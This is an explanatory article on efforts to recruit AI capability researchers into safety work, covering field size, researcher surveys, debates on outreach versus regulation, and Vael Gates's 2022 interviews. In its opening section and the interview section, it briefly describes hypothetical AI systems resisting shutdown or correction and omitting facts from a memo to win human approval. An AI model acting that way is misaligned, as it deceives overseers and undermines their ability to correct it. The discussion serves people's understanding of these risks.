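# Recruiting AI capability researchers into safety work

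## Who builds AI, who works on its safety, and how the two groups came into contact

Since the mid-2010s, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to win over the researchers who build it. They talk with those researchers at conferences, pay for them to retrain, write up research problems that suit their skills, and hire them into safety teams. This is one branch of field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a research field grows. Its goal is a transition, meaning a lasting shift in a person's main work from capability research, or from another field, to safety research.

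Much of the measured evidence comes from students and people early in their careers, who have little to give up by switching to safety work. The findings may not hold for an established researcher with a well-paid job at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind).

### Capability research and safety research

Capability research mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Examples include designing a training method that gets a model to write longer and more reliable programs, and halving the computing power a model needs to answer a question. Safety research mainly aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. A safety researcher might test whether a model behaves differently when its instructions contain signs that it is being tested, or build a monitor that raises an alarm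 when an AI agent tampers with its own activity logs. Safety research includes alignment research, which aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

These definitions classify work by its aim, but some work also has effects that its researchers did not intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard example of work that is hard to classify. In the form now common, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential early version in 2017 as a way to convey goals that nobody can write down as a formula, which is an alignment problem. The same technique later helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for, so work that began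 as safety research also became one of the more commercially valuable pieces of capability research of its decade.

The basic worry about advanced AI is that training can produce a system that does well on every test and still pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards and then test it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In a weak system, a wrong goal is an ordinary fault that developers find and repair, but it becomes dangerous in a system that plans better than people do. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so such a system could end up working against the people who try to correct it. If AI systems also come to do most AI research, progress could speed up and leave people less time to notice mistakes.

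For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including current and former staff of frontier AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics expressed more scepticism about explosive growth than the company researchers did. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

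### The size of the two groups

According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Slightly more than half of the 2025 group did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Such counts add up the staff of organisations known for safety work, so they miss university researchers who never called their work AI safety and include some staff of broad institutes who spend much of their time on other questions.

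Capability researchers are harder to count. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found no existing list even of AI researchers in general, so they built one from papers posted to a public repository in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The 43,325 papers had 165,226 different authors. That count is very broad because it includes scientists who apply AI tools to other subjects and social scientists who study AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its long-running survey of AI researchers gives a narrower count. In 2023 the survey team wrote to around 20,000 authors, everyone from six leading publication venues whose contact details it could find.

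The narrow figure is about 33 times the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, and the broad figure is about 275 times that number. These are not ratios of capability researchers to safety researchers, because both lists include safety researchers and many people whose work fits neither definition. The lists also miss people at frontier AI companies who do not publish, whom recruiters would most like to reach. Safety researchers still appear to be a small minority, probably outnumbered by tens to one.

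The gap may be widening, as 80,000 Hours reports that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both staff and funding. But Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 safety research fellows in 2026, more people than the whole field employed a year earlier.

Money for safety has grown faster than staff. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check the 2025 figure, which Coefficient supplied privately, and Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Funding has clearly grown, though, and the comparison if anything understates the growth, because it sets one funder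 against all the donors of 2017.

Grantmakers at Coefficient and other large funders told 80,000 Hours that a shortage of staff to assess grants limits how much they give. Employers in the field also struggle to find experienced people, and money has not so far solved either shortage. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a few have the skills the employer wants, and AI companies can offer the strongest candidates millions of dollars.

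### How contact began

The early warnings came mostly from people who did not build AI systems. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, later developed the argument at length. AI researchers kept their distance. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which includes an academic researcher's recollections of the period, traces their caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for promising more than it could deliver and its members learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions.

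In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies and people who had been writing about the risks. An open letter followed within days. It emphasized the benefits of AI, called for research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and came with a document of suggested research questions. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Researchers could sign the letter without believing that catastrophe was likely, which helps explain its broad support but also makes a signature weak evidence of how worried the signatory was.

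By 2017, researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of practical research topics, and both OpenAI and DeepMind had small safety teams. Capability researchers at these two organisations could now move into safety work without leaving their employer or profession.

Academics at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, were still averse to speculating about the far future, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* The same account reports that the possibility of AI systems improving themselves was arguably the main topic at an event the safety nonprofit FAR.AI organised in October 2026, and that attendees seemed to regard it as the most urgent development to address. People who accept an invitation from a safety nonprofit are not typical, but the account also attributes the change to the fact that so many capabilities already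 exist that the discussion no longer needs much speculation.

Public statements became blunter over the same years. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2026, Hsiao reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had called for an international framework that could slow frontier development if risks outpaced human oversight.

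The two groups now also plan research together. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers, along with people from governments and civil society, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its organisers revised the text over several rounds of comments from participants.

### What conference authors think of safety research

Surveys of authors at the main machine-learning conferences capture a wider range of views than open letters, which record only the views of those who choose to sign. They show that opinion had shifted well before the chatbots of the 2020s. In a 2016 survey, 47% of respondents said that AI safety should have more priority than it did. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked 524 authors a similar question in September and October 2019, and 68%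 said safety should have more priority.

The two surveys defined safety differently. The 2016 questionnaire described safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks" and not at improving capabilities, which is close to the definition given above. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues described safety more broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving as their operators intend. A researcher who wants products to work but has no interest in catastrophic risk could endorse that. Zhang and colleagues caution that the change in definition may account for some of the rise.

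In the 2023 round of the original survey, the team gave some respondents the 2016 definition and others the same definition with research on bias added to the examples. Answers to the two versions did not differ significantly, and 70% of the 1,329 people who answered wanted more priority for safety research. Wording therefore cannot explain most of the increase since 2016. A change in the sample might explain part of it, because the team had widened its pool from two publication venues to six, though nearly all of the rise had already happened by 2022. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists those results as still to come.

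Few of these respondents were people a recruiter would meet at a frontier AI company. In the 2019 survey, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and they had lower scores on a common measure of citations. Experts can also be concerned about safety without knowing much about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned, which may be because reading about the subject makes people worried or because worried people read more about it.

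Researchers appeared much less worried in a survey that asked a different kind of question. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. In the same survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

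Each survey team has criticised the other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as forecasters by asking them for the probability of human extinction, and that this hides the variety of their concerns. AI Impacts replies that its survey did more to limit bias, and that its median estimate of at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad holds even among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts also puts the other survey's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 7.6% figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4% figure matches the 4,260 people whose answers were analysed, out of 99,516 invited.

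The results conflict less than the teams' remarks about each other suggest. A researcher can think that safety deserves more attention, put the chance of disaster at 5%, and still worry most about fraud or fake news. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey went further and favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

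None of these questions was about what researchers would do with their own careers. The 2023 survey came closest, with a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not consider it more valuable to work on at that time than other problems.

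## The argument for winning over the builders instead of only criticising them

A researcher can agree that safety deserves more attention and still see no reason to change jobs. People who want to recruit established capability researchers therefore have to explain why this is worth the effort, since they could spend the same hours teaching students, who have less to give up, or campaigning for laws. They argue that capability researchers have valuable knowledge and credibility, and that each one who moves to safety strengthens safety research while weakening capability research.

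### Skill and authority

An experienced capability researcher knows how to train large models, run experiments on them and tell a real result from a fault in the setup. Much safety research needs the same skills, which are scarce in the field. An equally talented student may take years to reach that level, and someone already in the field has to teach them.

Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on *Ways to buy time* (2022), by Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, that machine-learning researchers often lack the technical skills or the attitude needed for good alignment work. Holtman wrote that treating AI's effects on society as a machine-learning problem makes about as much sense as treating the effects of the steam engine as a problem in steam engineering. This objection is strong for questions about law, institutions or whose goals an AI system should serve, but weaker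 for work such as testing models or building monitors, which requires people who can run experiments.

Builders also decide whether a safety method gets used once it exists. Suppose someone found a reliable way to align AI systems that made training 10% more expensive. An outsider could publish the method but could not make a company adopt it. If the method were a set of rough fixes that engineers had to readjust for every new model, it would work only if those engineers cared enough to do this properly each time. This is a reason to persuade builders even if none of them change jobs, because capability researchers can take the fixes seriously in their current roles.

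Advocates often make the argument from authority by comparing AI with climate change. Governments have struggled to limit fossil fuel emissions even though climate scientists are almost unanimous about the long-term harm. Policy would be harder still if climatology did not exist and the only acknowledged experts on the effects of fossil fuels were engineers and executives at oil companies. One advocate of AI safety argued for years that AI policy was in this position. Outsiders could try to build a separate field of AI risk studies, but convincing the industry's own experts would be better, because the people with the most authority would then be asking for limits. On this view, advocates should avoid antagonising the industry and wait to call for bans.

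By 2022 the same advocate had come to favour organised efforts to slow down research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most intellectual work that people do. One reason was that the advocate now expected AGI around 2030 rather than 2040, which left less time for patient persuasion. Another was that the advocate no longer felt confident that a ban would become easier as AGI came closer and alarming failures alerted people to the danger. Both reasons concern whether persuasion can work soon enough, and they don't show that builders' opinions carry little weight with governments.

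The comparison fits less well than it used to. AI safety is now a field of its own, and some of the most respected scientists in AI warn about the risks in public. But a government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do still depends heavily on the company that built it.

### The plan to recruit everyone

Other advocates put more emphasis on what capability research loses when someone leaves. A 2022 essay made a comparison with Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also tries to delay the programme through sanctions, sabotage and persuading nuclear scientists to defect. For Israel, each year of delay is a gain, even if Iran eventually gets the bomb. The essay argued that people who expect AGI to be catastrophic, and who doubt that safety research will succeed in time, should value delay in the same way. It called it strange that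 so few of them were trying to talk AGI researchers out of their work, and it advocated nonviolent persuasion, run by an institution that could test different approaches and help people find other careers.

The essay's author had tried this once, with members of EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that publicly released large language models. After about an hour of polite argument, some members conceded that publishing a particular technical advance had been a mistake. The group later did more alignment research with its models, though the author could not tell whether the conversation had made a difference. EleutherAI's members already believed that alignment mattered, so the episode is poor evidence about researchers who do not. A reader of the essay pointed out that most capability researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share that belief.

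In April 2022 a behavioural scientist proposed a "grand strategy" to recruit all capability researchers into safety work until someone had solved the alignment problem. Advocates would talk to researchers one-to-one and learn from experience which approaches worked. Newcomers would mentor further newcomers so that the field could grow exponentially. The effort would have to reach AI researchers around the world, because recruiting only in the San Francisco Bay Area would leave plenty of talent for capability work elsewhere.

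The proposal compared capability research to burning fossil fuels and safety research to developing green energy. A company that advances AI keeps much of the profit while everyone shares the risk, so competition pushes each company forward even if all of them would be safer going slowly. The behavioural scientist doubted that safety organisations could attract researchers with money, since they were competing with some of the richest companies in the world. Prestige looked more promising, because oil companies pay well but aren't admired, and capability research might one day have a similar reputation.

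A long critical reply objected to the scale of the plan. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2019, and there were hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and engineers in total. Talking to each of them would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours, and possibly millions. A million hours is about 500 years of full-time work. One participant estimated that there were only around 300 alignment researchers in the world that year, so the whole field would have had to stop its research for well over a year to hold a million hours of conversations.

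The critic also doubted that the conversations would succeed. Several prominent AI researchers had probably spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk and remained unconvinced. Most capability researchers had good pay, high status and work they enjoyed, and their employers spent heavily to keep them. No marketing campaign had ever persuaded hundreds of thousands of people to leave jobs like these for a field that was frustrating and hard to enter. A clumsy campaign could also make researchers less willing to consider safety work.

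Even willing recruits would have had few places to go. A collaborator on the grand strategy acknowledged that one training programme had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants and another had accepted 40 of 200. The critic thought more mentors would solve only part of the problem, because the field had not yet agreed on its central questions or how to answer them. Training programmes have grown a lot since then, but most fellowships are for people early in their careers.

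It was also unclear whether safety research needed most of the world's AI researchers. It needs enough people to solve the alignment problem in time, and nobody knows how many that is. The critic thought it could be twice as many as work on capabilities, or a millionth as many. If the number is small, recruiting talented students who already care about the problem may take less effort than winning over capabilities researchers.

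These objections rule out recruiting everyone, but they are much weaker against a plan to recruit a few researchers. The collaborator answered that a handful of companies and leading universities accounted for 80% of progress, and that fewer than 1,000 people were pushing general capabilities forward. An advocate could hope to speak to all of them. The critic agreed that the relevant group was much smaller than the profession but remained pessimistic about persuading it. Better arguments alone were unlikely to succeed where earlier ones had failed. A serious attempt would have to study those failures and prepare for times when researchers might be more receptive, such as after an accident or a startling advance.

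### What one transition is worth

The disagreement about numbers matters because it changes what a transition achieves. The critic suggested that both kinds of research may have logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same expected benefit, whether a field grows from 100 people to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. With *S* safety researchers and *C* capability researchers, the value of the situation is then

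*V* = *a* ln(*S*) − *b* ln(*C*).

Here *a* measures how much a proportional increase in safety work helps, and *b* measures how much a proportional increase in capability work hurts. Moving one person raises *S* by one and lowers *C* by one. When both groups are large, the gain is approximately

*a*/*S* + *b*/*C*.

If *a* and *b* are both 1, and there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers, the added safety work is worth 1/1,000 and the lost capability work is worth 1/10,000. About 91% of the gain therefore comes from the added safety work, and the other 9% comes from slowing down capability research.

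If only 1,000 people drive general progress, each accounts for a larger share of it. Setting *C* to 1,000 makes both terms 0.001, so half the gain now comes from slowing capability research. This is the strongest numerical support for focusing on frontier AI companies.

By the same formula, a student who would otherwise have gone into an unrelated field adds *a*/*S* and subtracts nothing from capability research. If a capability researcher and a student do equally good safety work, and *a* equals *b*, the researcher is worth 1 + *S*/*C* students.

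| Safety researchers | Capability researchers | Share of the gain from added safety work | Value of one transition, in students of equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30,000 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 2 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 99% | 1.01 |

With ten capability researchers for each safety researcher, recruiting a capability researcher makes sense only if it costs at most 10% more than recruiting an equally able student. It probably costs far more. The case for approaching established researchers then depends on whether they would be better at safety work than students, or on their influence over other people.

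The last row of the table shows a weakness in the argument for setting *C* at 1,000. Anyone who counts only the most important capability researchers should count safety researchers the same way. A participant in a related debate guessed that about 30 people were advancing the frontier of alignment research and about 3,000 the frontier of capabilities. The ratio is then 100 to 1, and almost all the gain again comes from added safety work.

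The model also assumes that nobody replaces the departing researcher, but companies normally refill valuable posts. If the replacement is 90% as good, capability research loses only a tenth of what the formula assumes, and even with 1,000 people on each side, the share of the gain from added safety work returns to 91%. The assumption that *a* equals *b* matters just as much, and no one has measured either quantity. If *b* were ten times *a*, slowing capability research would supply half the gain even in the case with 10,000 capability researchers.

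The formula also omits factors that are harder to express as numbers. A respected researcher who moves to safety may bring colleagues along, but a brilliant engineer may turn out to be a mediocre safety researcher. Some safety work speeds up capability research, and the people who leave a company may have been its most careful employees. Progress also depends on computing power, and if AI systems take over much of the research, the number of human researchers will matter less. Finally, the formula treats delay as equally useful at any time. Many people in the safety field think a month to study a nearly dangerous system would be worth much more than a month today, and careful companies that slow down early may use up the lead that would have given them that month.

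### Buying time, and who decides

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez moved the discussion from recruiting people to delaying AGI. Until a few months earlier, they had nearly always encouraged technically skilled people to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought that about half of alignment researchers should work on "buying time" instead.

A reader expressed the reasoning as a formula. A researcher who does an average amount *x* of alignment work each year, with *n* years left before AGI, contributes *xn*. If the same person instead delays AGI by *m* years, and *p* other people use the extra time for alignment research, the contribution is *xmp*. Delay is better when *mp* > *n*. With 300 alignment researchers and ten years left, a delay of about 12 days would be enough.

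Persuading individual researchers to stop working on capabilities delays AGI very little. Suppose 30,000 people work on capabilities and progress depends only on their number. Persuading one of them to stop for a year then delays AGI by about 18 minutes. An alignment researcher who spends a year on persuasion has to cause a delay of about 29 hours to make up for the lost research, which would mean persuading 100 people to stop for a year. A single decision by a company to keep an important result to itself, or by a government to restrict large training runs, could delay AGI by months.

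The debate therefore turned to who makes such decisions. In their follow-up, Orpheus16 and colleagues listed direct outreach to AGI researchers, at the leading companies more than in academia, among their three most important proposals. Another alignment researcher thought this was still too vague. In that researcher's view, advocates should work out who decides, for example, whether a company publishes an advance, and explain to those people in detail why they should decide differently. The researcher thought that making ordinary employees a little more worried would achieve much less for the same effort.

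Larsen replied with a story about an ordinary employee who notices during a training run that a system is rapidly becoming far more capable than any human. The employee stops the run and takes the evidence to the company's leaders, who warn their main rival, and both companies pause to work on alignment. The story depends on junior staff who understand the danger and on leaders who listen to them. The critic thought that in organisations of more than about 100 people, incentives usually matter more than what individuals believe. If a company rewards teams whose products pass a safety test, the teams will learn to pass the test, even if every member is vaguely worried about AI. A rule against publishing capability advances would be easier to keep, because everyone can see when somebody breaks it.

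Holtman thought it was a mistake to focus on researchers at all. Researchers usually cannot stop a company from building something dangerous, though its managers can. Researchers also cannot control what other people do with a technology once it has spread, and when one company withheld a model, another often released an equally good one soon afterwards. Holtman would have directed the effort at regulators, the managers who decide on product releases, and the people who use AI systems.

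Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, objected that people often made the case for alignment work badly. Of at least 19 people Shah had asked to make it, only two had done so without a clear flaw. OpenAI had trained a language model called InstructGPT to follow instructions, and it mostly did what users wanted. Many of the people Shah asked had no good answer to why a larger version would not do the same. Shah expected researchers who accepted bad arguments to pursue useless solutions, and had noticed that people who call AI safety important often do nothing about it. Shah concluded that wide-scale outreach would probably do more harm than good.

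Shah chose the people and judged their answers, so two out of 19 is only a rough impression of how capability researchers respond. One reader thought people could learn to make the case well within a few months. Another thought it would help if researchers generally felt that the risk is real, even if some of their reasons were poor, but agreed with Shah that the average attempt at direct outreach would be slightly harmful. The proposal is then reduced to a small effort by people who know both the arguments and the technology. Shah thought several of the other proposals were good but best carried out from within the companies' own safety teams.

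Another 2022 essay accepted that incentives were the main obstacle and concluded that advocates should try to change the industry's habits, because persuading some researchers to switch fields would not be enough if the rest of the industry carried on as before. The essay used an estimate of 49 capability researchers for every safety researcher. At that ratio, if every capability researcher spent 2% of their time on alignment, the total effort would roughly double without anyone switching fields. This assumes that an hour from a distracted capability researcher is worth as much as an hour from a specialist, which is unlikely. But when one group is so much larger than the other, small changes in many researchers' work can matter as much as a few researchers switching fields.

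An alignment researcher objected that even an industry that took the risk seriously would only gain time. Someone would still have to solve the technical problem before computing power became cheap enough for a careless amateur to build a dangerous system. The essay's author replied that an industry persuaded of the risk would do that work itself.

### Pressure from outside

If managers and incentives matter more than individual researchers, advocates might do better to appeal to voters and governments. Yudkowsky came to this conclusion in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All* (2023). Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause human extinction, they responded that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of trying to get people in the industry to take the danger seriously.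 He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs.

Law has an advantage over private persuasion because it also binds people who are not persuaded. A company can replace a worried researcher who resigns, and rivals can overtake a worried company that slows down. Governments could remove both problems by enforcing a limit on training runs everywhere. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives another reason to doubt that persuading researchers will be enough. If language models become good enough to improve AI designs themselves, progress could continue with far fewer human researchers.

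One argument against public pressure is that the safety field could lose the cooperation of AI companies and researchers. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI safety to a world where oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. He wrote that AI companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and that most AI researchers were neutral or positive about safety. If the safety movement tried to stop their research, he argued, they might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, which would make them harder to recruit.

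Alexander also argued that shame works best on the companies that least deserve it. In 2022 the most responsive were likely to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all had ties to the safety movement. If they slowed down, the lead might pass to companies that cared less about safety. He illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He acknowledged that a much longer delay could change the answer, since 30 extra years might transform alignment research.

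AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) listed similar points among the usual reasons for not trying to slow AI down. One was that agitating for slower progress would betray friends in capability research, whose goodwill helped get safety taken seriously inside the companies. These friendships are useful, but they also give advocates a motive to avoid conclusions their friends would dislike. The argument is convincing only if the friendships lead the companies to make safer decisions, and the existence of a well-funded safety team does not establish that they do.

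Government attention could also speed up AI development. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argued that if campaigners convinced the US government that AI was important, it would develop AI for military purposes, as it had done with other powerful technologies over the past century, rather than regulate it to a halt. Readers replied that few policy organisations were asking for a pause. Most wanted more openness from AI companies, more money for safety research or preparations for international agreements, all of which could be useful even if development did not slow.

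Private persuasion carries the same danger. Elon Musk accepted the warnings about AI and then helped found OpenAI, which became one of the companies racing to build AGI. At least one advocate had avoided talking to governments for fear of drawing them into a race, but changed course after the release of ChatGPT set one off anyway.

A commenter on *We can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration* raised a further objection, arguing that slower AI progress helps only if safety research does not slow down as well. The commenter expected US regulation to burden both capability and safety research with lawyers and paperwork, perhaps safety research more, and trusted Anthropic's conduct more than the government's. This does not show that every rule would slow safety research, but it is a reason to write rules carefully, for instance by limiting the largest training runs and leaving small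 experiments alone.

Some of the older case against pressure has weakened since 2022. In his warning, Alexander assumed that AI researchers would see demands for a slowdown as an attack on their profession. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. They may not welcome protesters outside their offices, but many researchers already support the kind of slowdown that campaigners ask for today.

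Engagement and pressure can therefore help each other. Researchers who warn about the risks give lawmakers expert support, and the prospect of a law gives worried researchers something to back that would also bind their competitors. Even the Astral Codex Ten essay, which favoured keeping good relations with the companies, considered rules that the leading companies would help to write. These companies might accept slow, careful development if the rules also kept new competitors out. The risk is that such rules would protect the companies from competition without making them much more careful.

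The two approaches still interfere with each other. The 2022 essay on changing the industry's habits warned that a successful public campaign would make life harder for AI companies and leave their researchers less willing to listen, so it proposed campaigning only if friendly persuasion failed. A person who has publicly called a company reckless will find it harder to get a private meeting with its engineers. Different people can do the two jobs, but researchers may not distinguish one safety advocate from another.

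Builders who accept the warnings could also leave capability research for work outside AI safety. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, argues for an AI equivalent of the environmentalists who promote alternative energy. These people would work directly on curing disease or producing abundant energy, without assuming that the world must build AGI first. In the logarithmic model, a capability researcher who makes this move contributes *b*/*C* but not *a*/*S*. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers, that is about a tenth of what an equally able student adds by joining the safety field.

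Other builders may support limits without changing their work. An OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, and that accelerating capabilities felt like a good thing to do. The employee opposed a pause on AI but would gladly support a pre-agreed ban on dangerous superintelligence. A campaigner for legislation would have found an ally inside a frontier AI company, even though a recruiter would count the conversation as a failure.

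## What researchers say when asked to consider safety work

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who later founded the outreach organisation Arkose, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI and the risks of very advanced systems. The interviews provided more systematic evidence than the handful of conversations behind most claims in that year's debates about how capability researchers would respond to a direct approach. The project's website, *Interviews*, presents the results, along with anonymised transcripts from the 83 people who agreed to share them.

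Gates drew 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. Only people willing to give up the time took part. The results mostly concern academics near the start of their careers. About half the interviewees were 30 or under, 38 were doctoral students, and only 15 were professors of any rank. Two-thirds worked only in universities, and 28 worked partly or wholly in industry. Gates sorted industry employers by size, not by what they built, so the figures do not show how people at frontier AI companies responded.

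### Two arguments and the replies to them

Gates first asked about AGI, giving a short history from the neural networks that transformed image recognition in 2012 to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The question was whether more money, talent and computing power, or some new method, would one day produce systems that could replace every human worker, including scientists and chief executives. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said yes. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. (The groups overlap because some people gave several answers.) Another 21 said only that it would never happen, most often because they could not see a path to it from current AI.

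Some people changed their answer as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never arrive, and nine of them also gave a date for it. Gates and a colleague checked four of those nine transcripts and found that people gave the date after saying never. Gates's impression was that people who had never thought about the subject were most likely to revise their estimates.

Gates next raised the alignment problem, asking interviewees to imagine telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a computer can optimise, and may continue to. Gates then asked interviewees what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who gave a view,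 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both.

Gates's other argument, about instrumental incentives, was that highly intelligent systems will have reason to keep people from shutting them off, and that this is dangerous. For example, the AI chief executive might notice that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. Its instructions require it to get human approval, which it seeks by sending a one-page memo, and it would do better at its task if the memo left out facts that might make people refuse. Of the 91 people who gave a view, 55 called the argument valid at some point.

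Interviewees who rejected the alignment argument often expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Others expected testing to catch faults before release, or thought designers would not choose an objective that caused trouble. Some pointed out that people are also badly aligned with one another and society still functions, while others said that a system need not be perfectly aligned to be safe. The most common replies to the argument about incentives were that designers would set the objective differently and that people or other AI systems would supervise the system.

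Several of these replies take disputed points for granted. Testing removes most of the danger only if tests reveal what a system is pursuing, and designers can avoid a bad objective only if they know how to write down a good one. The comparison with humans is reasonable for systems about as capable as people, but weaker for systems that could outplan everyone supervising them. It is harder to judge whether ordinary research will solve the problem. It could, but somebody has to do that research, and many interviewees assumed that companies, governments or society in general were already dealing with the problem. Gates suggested telling such people how small the safety field is compared with the effort to build AI.

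Other interviewees had different priorities. Seventeen worried more about people misusing AI than about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. A recruiter cannot answer them by explaining the alignment problem again, because a researcher can accept both of Gates's arguments and still think surveillance or war matters more.

### Who was interested in alignment research

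Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment, or what it would take to get them to. Of the 55 who gave some kind of answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested and three already did such work. The 24% probably overstates interest among researchers in the profession, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had dismissed AGI or the two arguments, so as not to frustrate them. If all the other interviewees would have said no, the share falls to 13%.

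Almost all of the 13 researchers who were interested attached conditions, saying they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said they had other research priorities and skills, or that they were not at the forefront of the relevant research and would be a poor fit. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first.

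Accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to these answers. Among the 50 people with a recorded view on both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument said no to working on alignment, as did 69% of those who rejected it. The comparison is imperfect because the sceptics Gates asked were probably the friendlier ones, but it does not suggest that researchers stayed away mainly because they found the argument unconvincing. Expecting AGI mattered more. All 13 potentially interested people thought it would happen, though here too Gates had asked fewer of the people who thought it would not.

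Gates thought interviewees had taken the question as a practical one and were considering whether they were free to take on another project, what they understood alignment to involve, and whether any of it was close to their existing work. Adding a project is a much smaller step than moving into safety work, and even among the 13, most had not made clear which they were considering.

### Six months later

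In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects. Gates also used the email to request permission to share transcripts, and did not send it to the other 11 interviewees because they had already given permission. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. Among all 97 interviewees, counting missing answers as no, the figures are 43% and 12%.

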